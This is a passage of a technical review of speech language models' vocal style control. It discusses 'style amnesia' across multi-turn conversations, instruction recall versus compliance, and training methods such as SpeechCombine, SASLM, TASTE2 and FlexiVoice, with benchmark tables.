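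There is firmer evidence that being able to control style does not guarantee that a model will adapt it to the user. GPT-4o Audio led the explicit production task by 17 percentage points but came fourth of five in single-turn implicit dialogues, with less than a third of the available points. When a user named an emotion, it could produce that emotion 96% of the time. An unsuitable tone in its replies is therefore probably due to failing to detect the user's style, failing to use it, or selecting the wrong style for the reply.

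This may also explain why GPT-4o-Audio gained more than Step-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni when Zhou and colleagues told the models the vocal cue. It already had good control of its voice, so it could make full use of the cue. Testing this would require giving the WavBench models the correct cue in the implicit dialogues. If control determines the benefit, GPT-4o-Audio should improve most and Kimi-Audio least.

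## Remembering a style instruction and still not following it

In WavBench's production test, the model replies straight after the user requests a style. But someone who asks an assistant to speak slowly usually wants it to keep speaking slowly. Lin and colleagues tested whether models keep using a requested style, in a paper first posted in December 2025 and published in the findings of the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. They found that models gradually drop the style and called the problem "style amnesia". The name doesn't quite fit, because most of the models could still state the instruction after they had stopped following it.

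### Four replies in one style

A simulated user opens each conversation with a style instruction and a question. For example, the user tells the model to speak fast throughout the conversation and asks how to fight off sleepiness. The user then keeps talking without mentioning the style again, and the model replies four times.

The ten styles are happy, sad, angry and neutral tones, North American and Indian accents, loud and quiet voices, and fast and slow speech. Each style has 100 opening questions, so every model takes part in 1,000 conversations. GPT-5 mini writes the user's responses to the model, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. Several earlier multi-turn tests used prewritten dialogues and scored only the model's last reply, so they couldn't show when a style disappeared.

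Lin and colleagues tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Live) and two open ones (Qwen2.5-Omni and Step-Audio 2 mini). Emotion2vec labels the emotion of each reply. Another classifier labels the accent, and it agrees with human listeners more closely than emotion2vec does. They judge speed and volume against the model's own normal reading of the same text.

### The degradation rate

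The instruction-following rate, $\mathrm{IF}_j$, is the percentage of conversations in which reply $j$ has the requested style. The degradation rate $D$ is the average drop from the first reply to the three later ones, with any rise counted as zero:

$$D = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=2}^{4} \max(\mathrm{IF}_1 - \mathrm{IF}_j,\ 0)$$

Suppose a model sounds sad in 90% of its first replies, then in 60%, 50% and 40% of the later ones. The drops are 30, 40 and 50 points, so $D$ is 40 points.

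Because rises count as zero, random variation can only increase $D$. A model that passed half of the comparisons by luck at every turn would have a degradation rate of about three points on average, so small differences mean little.

A more serious problem is that the degradation rate $D$ can't exceed the first-turn rate. Step-Audio 2 mini sounded angry in 1% of its first replies and in none of the later ones. Its degradation rate for anger is 1.0, the lowest of the five models, because its first-turn rate was so low. The table gives the first-turn rate, then the degradation rate.

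| Model | Sad | Angry | Indian accent | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 / 26.7 | 30.5 / 13.7 | 100 / 1.7 | 89 / 3.3 | 100 / 8.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85 / 65.3 | 39 / 34.7 | 89 / 49.7 | 87 / 4.0 | 99 / 20.9 |
| Gemini Live | 72 / 21.3 | 24 / 14.0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 9.7 | 99 / 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 17 / 14.3 | 5 / 3.7 | 0 / 0 | 47 / 14.3 | 40 / 0 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 17 / 14.0 | 1 / 1.0 | 33 / 5.0 | 89 / 27.0 | 81 / 27.0 |

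GPT-4o mini is the best of the five models at sounding sad in its first reply, but its rate falls from 85% to 9% by the fourth. Qwen2.5-Omni loses a larger share of its initial rate, 84% compared with 77% for GPT-4o mini. Its degradation rate is lower, at 14.3 against 65.3, because it started at only 17%.

Not every style fades. Gemini Live kept its Indian accent in all 400 replies, and GPT-4o's rate fell only to 97%.

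### Styles the models use anyway

A low degradation rate can also mean that the model would have used the style without an instruction. Happy tones and North American accents hardly faded. Lin and colleagues suspected that these were the models' defaults, so they checked the replies from the speed and volume tests, where nobody had asked for an emotion or an accent. Between 92% and 98% of each model's replies sounded happy or neutral. At least 99% had a North American accent for every model except Step-Audio 2 mini, at 77%.

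Some instructions had little effect. Qwen2.5-Omni sounded happy in about 80% of its replies when the user asked for happiness, and in 77% when she asked only for a particular speed or volume. Step-Audio 2 mini sounded neutral in about 4% of its replies whether or not she asked for a neutral tone.

By the fourth turn, the instruction to sound sad had almost no effect on GPT-4o mini's voice. Only 9% of its replies still sounded sad, and with no emotion specified, about 7% had sounded neither happy nor neutral.

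### Speed and volume in both directions

The rates for speed and volume are harder to interpret, because a model's conversational voice may differ from its reading voice for reasons unrelated to the instruction. In the fourth turn, Qwen2.5-Omni seems to have spoken slowly whichever speed it was told to use, passing 76% of the "slow" tests but only 27% of the "fast" ones.

Adding the two rates removes this bias. If a model ignores the instruction and speaks faster than its own reading in 27% of conversations, it will pass 27% of the "fast" tests and about 73% of the "slow" ones. Its two rates will add up to 100 however slow it is. A simple measure of control is therefore

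$$C = \mathrm{IF}(\text{fast}) + \mathrm{IF}(\text{slow}) - 100$$

A score of 0 means that the instruction has no effect, and 100 means that the model always changes its speed in the requested direction. The same sum works for loud and quiet. Applied to the published rates, it gives these scores for the first and fourth replies:

| System | Speed: first / fourth | Volume: first / fourth |
|---|---|---|
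| GPT-4o | 89 / 68 | 60 / 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86 / 50 | 77 / 60 |
| Gemini Live | 98 / 83 | 52 / 55 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −13 / 3 | 7 / 0 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 70 / 4 | 2 / 0 |
| Cascade | 100 / 99 | 95 / 96 |

With 100 conversations per style, a score within about 14 points of zero is consistent with no control. Step-Audio 2 mini controls its speaking speed well at first but not at all by its fourth reply. Neither open model ever controls its volume, which matches Qwen2.5-Omni's results in StyleBench.

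Gemini Live's control of volume did not fade. Its voice got louder relative to its reading voice, whatever the user had asked for. As a result, its rate for "quiet" fell from 95% to 82%, which counts as degradation, while its rate for "loud" rose from 57% to 73%. Lin and colleagues conclude that loud speech is harder for models than quiet speech, but part of that difference may come from a similar bias in volume.

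### Recalling the instruction

A model might drop a style because it can't recall the instruction, or because it recalls the instruction but doesn't follow it. To find out which, Lin and colleagues reran some of the conversations and, before each reply after the first, asked the model what the user had originally said about its speaking style. GPT-5 mini checked the answers.

| Model and style | Correct recall at turns 2 / 3 / 4 (%) | Degradation without the question | Degradation with it |
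|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, sad | 100 / 100 / 100 | 65.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, Indian accent | 93 / 93 / 94 | 49.7 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o, sad | 100 / 100 / 100 | 26.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemini Live, sad | 100 / 99 / 97 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, sad | 85 / 56 / 55 | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, fast | 83 / 62 / 57 | 27.0 | 29.0 |

GPT-4o mini always recalled the instruction to sound sad, yet its degradation rate in ordinary conversations was 65.3 points. These results come from separate runs, so they don't show the model stating the instruction and ignoring it in the same conversation. But its degradation rate was still 30.3 points just after it correctly stated the instruction, which does show this. If its first-turn rate was again 85%, it sounded sad in only about 55% of those replies.

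Still, restating the instruction cut GPT-4o mini's average degradation rate over the four styles in this experiment from 35.0 to 11.7 points. The question may work because it puts a fresh copy of the instruction just before the reply, or because the model is more likely to follow a style it has stated in its own words. A run in which the user only repeats the instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

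The gain for GPT-4o is less certain because the model sometimes returned text without any audio. In the sadness test with the recall question, 15 of the 100 conversations failed this way even after three retries, and the researchers left them out of the scores.

Step-Audio 2 mini also forgot the instruction to speak fast, recalling it only 57% of the time by the fourth turn. Some of its wrong answers named a different style or were meaningless. But forgetting can't explain the whole decline. If the model spoke fast 89% of the time when it recalled the instruction, the same rate as in its first replies, and 50% of the time when it didn't, its degradation rate would be about 13 points, less than half of the actual 29.

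In a more extreme example from an earlier version of the paper, Lin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni never produced the Indian accent it was told to use, although it recalled the instruction in at least 92% of cases at every later turn. A model can evidently state an instruction without being able to carry it out.

### Why the style fades

Lin and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring attention in Step-Audio 2 mini. When a language model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes, and the weights add up to 100%. The words of the style instruction received about 8% of the weight in the first reply, under 2% in the second, and about 0.6% in the fourth. The researchers take this drop as a sign that models have no reliable way to keep attending to a lasting instruction.

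Attention to the instruction falls along with style control, but the first may not cause the second. As a conversation grows, an instruction of fixed length becomes a smaller part of it, so its share of attention would shrink even if the model treated all tokens equally. Information from the instruction can also reach a reply indirectly, through later tokens that attended to it. Researchers could test for causation by increasing the attention weight on the instruction during the fourth turn and checking whether the style returns.

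Another of their experiments gives better evidence because it changes when the instruction arrives. The user asks for anger in the first turn and sadness in the second. GPT-4o sounded sad in 82% of its second replies when the request for sadness had just arrived, compared with 65% when it had arrived one turn earlier. The rate then fell again in later replies, to 55% and then 40%. So the rate depends on how recently the user asked for sadness rather than on the turn itself, although in this test the user had also asked for a different emotion before.

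A second instruction can weaken the first even when the two are compatible. When Gemini Live was told only to speak fast, it still did so in 85% of its fourth replies. When the user added in the second turn that it should also sound angry, that figure fell to 46%, which is no better than chance. Only 5% of the replies sounded angry. The model may have treated the new instruction as a replacement for the old one.

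General deterioration is another possible cause. Full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time, can break down in long conversations even when they have no style instruction to follow. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten-minute conversations with four of these models. For one model, PersonaPlex, the quality of what it said fell from 4.90 to 1.08 out of 5, and its voice drifted from how it sounded in the first minute.

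This is unlikely to explain style amnesia, which appears by the second reply, while the conversations still make sense. GPT-5 mini rated their coherence between 3.5 and 4.4 out of 5. But the remedy might also work for style amnesia. Kim and colleagues trained models to behave in long conversations as they do in short ones, and also compressed the older parts of the conversation. Together these reduced the decline in content and voice by 71% to 96%. Nobody seems to have tried the same training with a style instruction.

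### Words and voice

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the words of the replies stayed sad or angry. They used GPT-5 mini to judge the emotion in the transcripts and emotion2vec to judge it in the voice. In all three models they examined, the emotion faded from the words and the voice together. This suggests that the speech decoder isn't the only source of the problem, because if it were, the words would have stayed sad or angry.

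However, systems can stay in character better in their words than in their voices. *RoleBreak* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems in role-plays that averaged about 22 turns. Judged from their words, the systems met between 51% and 80% of the criteria for staying in character, but their voices expressed a suitable emotion in at most 14.7% of the relevant turns. Four of the systems were cascades that differed only in their text model. Increasing the text model's size from 2 to 27 billion parameters raised the score for staying in character from 58.6 to 80.3, but the score for vocal emotion only from 13.0 to 14.1.

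*RoleBreak* tests memory for a style only indirectly, because the system must work out a suitable emotion from its role and the situation. The emotion scores are also close to what random labels would give with eight emotions to choose from. They show that all nine systems did badly, but not which did worse or whether any declined over time.

### System messages

Developers usually set an assistant's lasting behaviour in a system message, which comes before the conversation and is supposed to take priority over what the user says. Lin and colleagues found that style instructions work less well in the system message than in the user's first message. The table shows how often the first reply had the requested style.

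| Model | Sad: system / user (%) | Indian accent: system / user (%) | Slow: system / user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 / 78 | 50 / 100 | 56 / 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33 / 85 | 0 / 89 | 62 / 99 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 4 / 17 | 32 / 32 | 50 / 81 |

The style also fades from this weaker start. By the fourth reply, GPT-4o's rate for the Indian accent had fallen from 50% to 6% when the instruction was in the system message, but was still 97% when the user gave the same instruction.

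Step-Audio 2 mini's control of speaking speed is a partial exception. On the combined measure of fast and slow speech, the model had less control with the system message in the first reply (29 against 70) but more in the fourth (23 against 4). The difference in the fourth reply is small enough to be chance.

The paper does not explain why system messages work so badly. Perhaps models learn style control mainly from examples in which the user makes the request. Until developers fix this, they can put the style instruction in the first user message and repeat it from time to time. Rewording it is unlikely to help. When Lin and colleagues tried two other phrasings with Step-Audio 2 mini, its speech slowed or sped up at each turn by almost the same amount as with the original phrasing.

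### An uneven comparison with the cascade

The cascade's synthesiser receives the style instruction at every turn, so it doesn't need to remember it. Its steady scores therefore don't show that cascades are better at keeping to an instruction. A fair test would either repeat the instruction to the speech language models at every turn, or give it only once to the cascade's text model, which would then have to pass it on to the synthesiser each time.

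The cascade is still useful as a control. It talks to the same simulated user about the same topics, and its scores stay steady, which shows that the styles remain possible to express in the later parts of these conversations.

The cascade's scores are not an upper bound on performance, although Lin and colleagues also treat them as one. The cascade sounded sad in 62% of its first replies and angry in 17%, while GPT-4o mini managed 85% and 39%. A model can evidently be better than the cascade at producing an emotion but much worse at sustaining it.

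### Remembering words and recognising a voice

The recall question tests memory for words. The instruction and the correct answer are both sentences, so a text model with a transcript could answer it perfectly. GPT-4o mini's perfect recall therefore doesn't show whether it can recognise sadness in a recording, which Lin and colleagues did not test. Their results show a gap between knowing an instruction and carrying it out, which is different from the gap between style understanding and style control.

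Poor style understanding could still contribute to the drift. A model that detected cheerfulness in its last reply could correct itself. Researchers could play a model its own first and fourth replies and ask which one sounds sadder. If it answers correctly, it can detect the drift but doesn't prevent it. If it can't tell, poor recognition might be one reason the drift goes uncorrected.

Some models may be unable to notice that they have stopped following a style instruction. *Vox-Infinity* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Step-Audio 2 saves memory by keeping the conversation's history as text. If Step-Audio 2 mini did the same in these tests, it had no record of how its earlier replies had sounded, only of their words.

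Cheng and colleagues tested how well models remember emotions they have heard. Their benchmark includes 5,380 multiple-choice questions about emotions in the earlier turns of long conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 62.7% of the questions correctly when the relevant turn was less than two minutes back, but 31.9% when it was more than eight minutes back.

Much of this may also be memory for words. When the researchers supplied the earlier turns as text, Gemini got 53.2% right overall, against 57.5% from the audio, and its accuracy fell even more steeply with distance. Some of the recordings come from acted conversations in which the words often reveal the emotion, although the researchers added neutral sentences spoken in synthetic emotional voices to reduce this.

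Lin and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. More recent models may keep to a style better, but the main test of lasting instructions, *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), doesn't measure this. It checks whether a model retains instructions over several turns, but it doesn't score the audio of the replies, and it leaves the retention of vocal instructions to future work.

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) extends that test to ten languages and to models from late 2026, again judging only the content. Meta's Muse-Spark 1.2 met all the requirements in 64.0% of conversations when it read the user's turns and in 32.4% when it heard them. Replacing the user's earlier turns with the model's own transcripts recovered more of this loss than replacing the latest turn. Unlike the attention measurements, this experiment changes one part of the input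 and observes the effect on the reply. Qwen3.8 Omni did almost equally well with text (60.9%) and speech (60.2%), so losing track of a spoken conversation is not inevitable. It is unknown whether Qwen3.8 Omni would also still sound sad in its fourth reply.

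## Training one capability and measuring the other

To test whether learning to speak expressively also helps a model recognise expression, researchers can train one ability and measure the other before and after. Four projects from 2026 each do part of this.

### Adding speech skills to a text model

Speech language models usually learn to handle requests about style through instruction tuning, or training on many requests paired with good responses. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers*, skipped this step for speech. Their model, SpeechCombine, gets its ability to follow instructions from a text model.

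The text model, Qwen3-8B, comes in two versions. The base version only continues a text, while the instruct version has had further training to follow instructions. Subtracting the base weights from the instruct weights gives the change that this further training made. Du and colleagues then trained the base version on about 30,000 hours of speech, which gave them a second change, and added both changes to the base weights:

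$$\theta_{\mathrm{SC}} = \theta_{\mathrm{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\mathrm{speech}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}}) + (\theta_{\mathrm{inst}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}})$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much of the speech training to keep, and is 0.85 in the main version. If one weight is 1.0 in the base version, 1.3 in the instruct version and 0.8 after speech training, it becomes 1.0 − 0.17 + 0.3 = 1.13 in SpeechCombine.

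Each sentence in the speech data has a transcript and a series of speech tokens, which record every word's duration, energy and pitch (median, range and slope). Many sentences also have a caption, such as one describing a high-pitched reading at medium pace that stresses the word "nose" and expresses anger. The tokens leave out accent and voice quality, so SpeechCombine cannot learn to detect or produce either. A speech recogniser transcribes the user's speech.

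In SpeechCombine's training data, the caption comes before the speech in 30% of sentences, after it in another 30%, and is missing from the rest. The first order trains the model to produce a described style, and the second trains it to describe the style of the preceding speech, so it is trained equally in both directions, with the same kind of captions and the same tokens. This qualifies the claim that the model handles speech tasks without training on them. Its training data contained no questions about a speaker's emotion or requests for a particular emotion, but it did contain many descriptions of style paired with matching speech.

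### Results on emotion and emphasis

Du and colleagues tested two aspects of style in both directions. For emotion, they used the UnderEmotion and GenEmotion tasks from URO-Bench. The generation score is the probability that emotion2vec assigns to the requested emotion, multiplied by one minus the word error rate. A reply with a probability of 0.6 and a word error rate of 0.1 would score 54 out of 100.

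For emphasis, the model either names the words that a speaker stressed or reads a sentence with stress on a given word. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the marked words that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of the correct words that are marked):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| System | Emotion: understanding | Emotion: generation | Emphasis: detection | Emphasis: generation |
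|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechCombine | 52.7 | 45.4 | 60.8 | 31.4 |
| Instruct version trained on the same speech | 47.2 | 24.2 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| Cascade (transcript only) | 55.4 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 52.4 | 48.1 | 17.0 | 26.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 63.7 | 28.0 | 19.9 | 21.7 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 74.7 | 39.3 | 28.8 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 48.5 | 33.5 | 43.0 | 65.0 |

The first two rows come from the same text model family and speech data, so the difference between them is due to the training method. Combining the weights improved all four scores, with the largest gain in emphasis detection.

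The emotion understanding scores are weak evidence of how well a model hears emotion in speech. The cascade, which receives only a transcript, beats both SpeechCombine and GPT-4o Audio, so a model can do well on this test by reading the words. Emphasis detection is a better test of hearing because stress is hard to predict from the words alone. On that test, the cascade scores 19.9 and SpeechCombine scores 60.8.

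SpeechCombine is better than GPT-4o Audio at detecting emphasis, but GPT-4o Audio is twice as good at producing it. As in WavBench, one test being harder than the other could not cause this reversal in ranking.

### Why generation was easier to elicit

Du and colleagues were surprised that their model, SpeechCombine, produced styles on request more readily than it recognised them. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When they asked which word a speaker had stressed, it tended to infer from the sentence's meaning which word *ought* to be stressed. They got it to use the sound by writing the first words of its reasoning for it, "Based on the prosody". They didn't need to do this when they asked it to speak with emotion or emphasis.

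They also used rules that force the model to output text and speech tokens in the right order. With the written reasoning switched off, removing these rules cut the emphasis detection score from 53.1 to 27.7, but the emotion generation score stayed at 36.4.

The capability that is easier to elicit is not necessarily the better one. SpeechCombine scores about twice as high on detecting emphasis as on producing it, although the production score also reflects errors by the automatic detector that grades it. The generation test also included a hint, since the prompt for emotional speech specified high arousal, meaning an intense delivery.

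The most likely reason for the difference is that a model can find a plausible answer to a question about stress in the words alone, and one built on a strong text model will tend to do so. The models in LISTEN and EMIS relied on the words in much the same way. A model can't rely on the words alone when it generates speech, because it has to output a pitch, a duration and an energy for every word.

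SpeechCombine's score of 53.1 without written reasoning fits this explanation. The phrase about prosody is part of the reasoning, so the model presumably reached that score without it. If so, SpeechCombine can detect stress without a reminder, and reasoning in words leads it back to relying on the transcript.

Du and colleagues instead attribute the weak emotion understanding to a lack of data. Only about 100 hours of their speech had captions that named an emotion, compared with more than 15,000 hours with information about emphasis. But the same 100 hours were available for emotion generation, where SpeechCombine came second among models of similar size. Captions about pitch and pace may have helped with generation. In one example, the user asks for excitement, and the model considers a higher pitch or a faster pace before choosing more energy. A model could in principle infer excitement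 from high pitch and energy, but nothing requires it to.

### Removing the captions and changing the mixture

In the first of two further experiments that each change one thing, Du and colleagues left the captions out of the training data. Emphasis detection fell from 60.8 to 0.4 and emotion generation from 45.4 to 27.2, while accuracy on spoken science questions hardly changed (86.6% to 84.8%). The captions therefore support both abilities, but detection depends on them far more. The model can probably still generate some emotional speech because most of the data are audiobooks. Narrators tend to read sad sentences sadly, so a model can learn some expression from transcripts and speech alone. Leaving out the captions removes training in both understanding and producing style, so this experiment can't show whether learning one helps the other.

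In the second experiment they varied $\lambda$, the share of the speech training that the final model keeps.

| $\lambda$ | Emotion: understanding | Emotion: generation | Emphasis: detection | Emphasis: generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 62.0 | 37.9 | 55.8 | 27.2 |
| 0.85 | 50.8 | 45.4 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| 0.90 | 51.0 | 42.0 | 64.6 | 32.2 |
| 0.95 | 37.8 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 32.7 |
| 1.00 | 29.9 | 43.2 | 60.5 | 30.2 |

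Because a single setting changes language and speech skills together, these results cannot show that better control makes a model worse at hearing. Emotion understanding and generation do seem to compete, since understanding halves and generation rises by five points between the lowest and highest settings. But emphasis detection, the better test of hearing, also rises by about five points. Du and colleagues observe that above 0.85 the model begins to lose the text model's knowledge. The emotion understanding test rewards a sensible, sympathetic answer, so its falling score probably reflects weaker language skills.

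### Training the voice of an existing model

In *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to give a more expressive voice to a model that could already listen and reply. Their system, SASLM, uses Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to process the user's speech and write the reply, and a new speech generator taken from the synthesiser CosyVoice2 to speak it.

Suppose a user says "I got the job" sadly and the model writes "Is everything all right?" For each text token of this reply, the language model has an internal state, a vector that reflects the current word and the conversation so far. That state may contain information about the user's sadness, but training shaped it for predicting text, so a speech generator may not be able to use it. SASLM adds a small network that compresses the state into an "intent" vector, which adjusts how the speech generator treats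 the word.

Training shapes the intent vector through two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid F, R, y_{<t}) + \beta \sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_i \mid h_i)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\alpha z_{i-1}, \sigma^2 I)\big)$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the speech tokens $y_t$, given the adjusted words $F$ and the user's audio $R$. The second penalises an intent vector $z_i$ for carrying more information from the internal state $h_i$ than necessary, or for changing abruptly from one token to the next. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, the intent vector changes slowly, as the tone of a sentence usually does. Because the speech generator already receives the words, the loss is lowest when the intent vector carries information that the words leave out.

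The training has three stages. In the first, the language model stays fixed while the new parts learn from about 2,000 hours of spoken dialogue. The second uses about 800 hours of expressive speech and adjusts the language model's last layer as well. In the third, the model generates 32 spoken versions of each reply, writes criteria for suitable emotion, prosody and naturalness, and scores the versions against them. It then learns to prefer the best versions to the worst. This last stage aligns the voice with the intended emotion because it checks whether that emotion is audible.

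The table compares SASLM with its base model. The first three rows come from spoken replies to EchoMind recordings.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | SASLM |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in pitch | 42.88 | 63.44 |
| Match between emotion in words and voice (%) | 21.44 | 35.61 |
| Overall expressiveness, rated by Gemini 2.5 Flash (1–5) | 3.79 | 4.33 |
| General audio understanding, MMAU (%) | 39.51 | 39.60 |
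| MMAU, speech questions only (%) | 39.04 | 39.63 |
| Implicit recognition in EchoMind replies | 3.24 | 3.24 |

The voice became much more expressive, while the understanding scores hardly changed. Three human raters also preferred SASLM to Qwen3-Omni, a model ten times its size, but preferred the commercial synthesiser GPT-4o mini TTS to SASLM. Like EchoMind's empathy score, these ratings measure adaptation, so they don't show whether SASLM would also sound sad on request.

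### What the unchanged understanding score means

MMAU is a weak measure of style understanding. It is a broad multiple-choice test of sound, music and speech, so a model could get worse at telling sadness from anger without much effect on its average. The smaller base model's score is also low compared with the 71.50% that the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni gets, so it may have been doing too badly for a decline to show. The implicit recognition score is more relevant, but it is based on ratings of the model's replies, not on whether the model can name an emotion. LISTEN's neutral sentences would be a better check.

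SASLM's training was also unlikely to change the model's understanding. The first stage kept the language model fixed, and the second trained only its last layer, at a tenth of the speech generator's learning rate. SASLM is therefore good evidence that developers can make a model more expressive without improving its understanding, though expressive training might still affect understanding if it changed the rest of the model.

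In the ablations, a version whose speech generator received only the words of the reply scored 4.17 for expressiveness after the first two stages. Adding the user's audio alone left the score at 4.17, adding the intent vector alone raised it to 4.21, and adding both raised it to 4.31. Self-scoring then raised it to 4.33. So 0.38 of the 0.54-point gain came from the new speech generator and its training data, before the model used its internal states to guide its voice. The words of a sympathetic reply often suggest a suitable tone, and a good synthesiser can produce that tone from the text.

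The intent vectors still show that the base model had more information about emotion than its speech expressed. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify emotions from different stages of processing. Its accuracy was 18.1% using the word vectors, 41.4% using the language model's internal states and 64.5% using the intent vectors. SASLM computes the intent vectors from the internal states, so they can't contain more information about emotion than those states do. The training mainly made that information easier to extract. Much of the problem that SASLM solves therefore lies between understanding and speaking, where the model has relevant information in a form it can't use to produce speech.

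### Asking TASTE2 for one style at a time

SASLM's speech generator is a separate component, which limits how much learning to speak can affect the rest of the model. In TASTE2, the language model receives the user's speech in the same form in which it produces its reply. Chen and colleagues pair each text token with one audio latent, a vector that describes how that piece of text sounds. "I got the job" becomes about four pairs, however slowly the speaker says it. The model combines each token's vector with its latent, then predicts the next text token and latent together.

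This shared form makes TASTE2 a good candidate for transfer between hearing and speaking, but the needs of the two can conflict. Before training the language model, Chen and colleagues build the latents from a limited set of codes. Without this restriction, the speech decoder predicted the right speech units about twice as often (46.8% against 23.6%), but the language model could not learn to predict such detailed latents, and its accuracy on text tokens fell from 38.7% to 9.2%. More acoustic detail should help a model to recognise style, but here it made speech much harder to generate.

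After pre-training on about 40,600 hours of speech, TASTE2 learned conversation from 1,493 hours of synthetic dialogue. In 249 of those hours, the user asks for a change of style and the assistant continues in the requested emotion. TASTE2 (Direct) starts from the instruct version of a text model, while TASTE2 (Merge) starts from the base version and later adds part of the difference between the instruct and base models, much as SpeechCombine does. Both then go through the same dialogue training.

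The table lists the earlier ratings of whispering and anger (from 1 to 5) alongside those of six other styles. The first column of scores comes from the continuation probe, and the other two come from requests for the style.

| Style | Continuing it, before dialogue training | On request, Merge | On request, Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4.87 | 4.15 | 3.53 |
| Slow | 4.27 | 3.00 | 3.77 |
| Happy | 3.80 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
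| Sad | 3.56 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Surprised | 3.33 | 2.42 | 3.42 |
| Whispering | 3.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Afraid | 2.40 | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| Angry | 2.00 | 1.33 | 3.33 |

Fast speech is the only style that scores above 3 in both versions, though slow speech comes close. Anger and surprise score above 3 only in the Direct version. Happiness, sadness, fear and whispering score poorly in both.

Since the two versions share their speech data and dialogue training, the two-point gap on anger must come from how they learned to follow instructions, or from chance. Each emotion had only four requests, so chance is hard to rule out for the smaller gaps. Merge has better language skills, answering 56.3% of spoken factual questions correctly compared with 53.0% for Direct, but Direct controls anger better. Combining weights doesn't always help with emotion, although SpeechCombine's results might suggest that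 it does.

### What continuing a style reveals

The continuation probe partly tests hearing and partly tests speaking. To continue a sad opening sadly, the model has to pick up the tone from the audio (or from the words, if they are sad too) and keep it going. Happiness and sadness both scored above 3.5 in the probe but at most 2.00 when the model was asked to produce them. These scores are stronger evidence than the single whispering item that a model can continue a style it can't produce when told to.

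Repeating the continuation probe after dialogue training would show whether that training damaged the model's ability to produce these styles. If the model could still continue a sad opening in the same style, it would lack only the link between the instruction and the style.

Chen and colleagues conclude that how well a model continues a style usually limits how well it can produce that style after dialogue training. The clearest exception is anger in the Direct version. But the probe used a model from before the merging step, which is apparently the predecessor of Merge, not Direct. The first column is therefore a proper "before" score only for Merge, and Direct's predecessor might already have been better at continuing anger.

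Neither test requires the model to name a style. The dialogue data include users who speak with different emotions, and the model also learns to predict their speech, so TASTE2's understanding of style could have improved, declined or stayed the same.

### From emotion to speed and pitch

Training can also transfer from one kind of control to another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlexiVoice*, trained a speech synthesiser that takes a written style instruction and, if the user wants, a recording of the voice to imitate. After general pre-training, it went through three further stages:

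1. It learned from pairs of recordings in which the same person reads the same sentence with different emotions, and only one recording matches the instruction.
2. It practised emotions that conflict with the sentence or with the voice recording, and an emotion recogniser and a check on the speaker's identity supplied the reward.
3. It practised varied and complex instructions, with Kimi-Audio judging the results.

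The researchers then asked for three levels of speed and three of pitch, and measured how well the output followed the requested order. In English, the rank correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.86 for speed and from 0.66 to 0.91 for pitch. In Chinese, it rose from 0.47 to 0.78 for speed and from 0.52 to 0.90 for pitch. Chen, Zhang and colleagues stress that they had not optimised the model specifically for speed or pitch.

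Many of the third stage's instructions listed explicit acoustic features, so the model probably practised speed and pitch there. That practice could explain some of the apparent transfer from emotion to other aspects of style. The stage-by-stage results allow a better comparison. They are based on 1,000 English instructions that specify acoustic properties such as pitch, speed, volume and accent.

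| Training after pre-training | Acoustic instructions followed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6 |
| Emotion stages only | 66.8 |
| Complex instructions only | 73.3 |
| Complex instructions, then emotion | 74.9 |
| Emotion, then complex instructions | 81.2 |

The emotion stages alone added 3.2 points. Even that gain may overstate the transfer, because the test also measures emotion. The large gain came with the complex instructions, so there is little evidence that emotion training alone improved FlexiVoice's control of speed and pitch.

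Emotion training may have prepared the model to learn complex instructions, though. Training on complex instructions raised the score by 9.7 points without earlier emotion training and by 14.4 points after it. Order also matters, since the same stages in reverse gave only 74.9%. The researchers think that emotion training at the end makes the model forget some of what it learned from the complex instructions. That would explain the low score for the reverse order, but not the larger gain when emotion training came first, which might come from more training in total.

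Like the models that recognise emotion, FlexiVoice can also be swayed by the emotion that the words suggest. Before the three stages, it produced the requested emotion in 72.4% of English sentences with neutral words, but in only 39.4% when the words suggested a different emotion, as when it had to sound happy while saying that it was sad about the rain. The first stage alone raised the 39.4% to 81.4%. Both recordings in each pair have the same words, so the model can only learn to prefer the right one from the delivery. Similar pairs might help a speech language model to recognise emotion, because it could no longer infer the answer from the transcript.

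### Training on description and synthesis together

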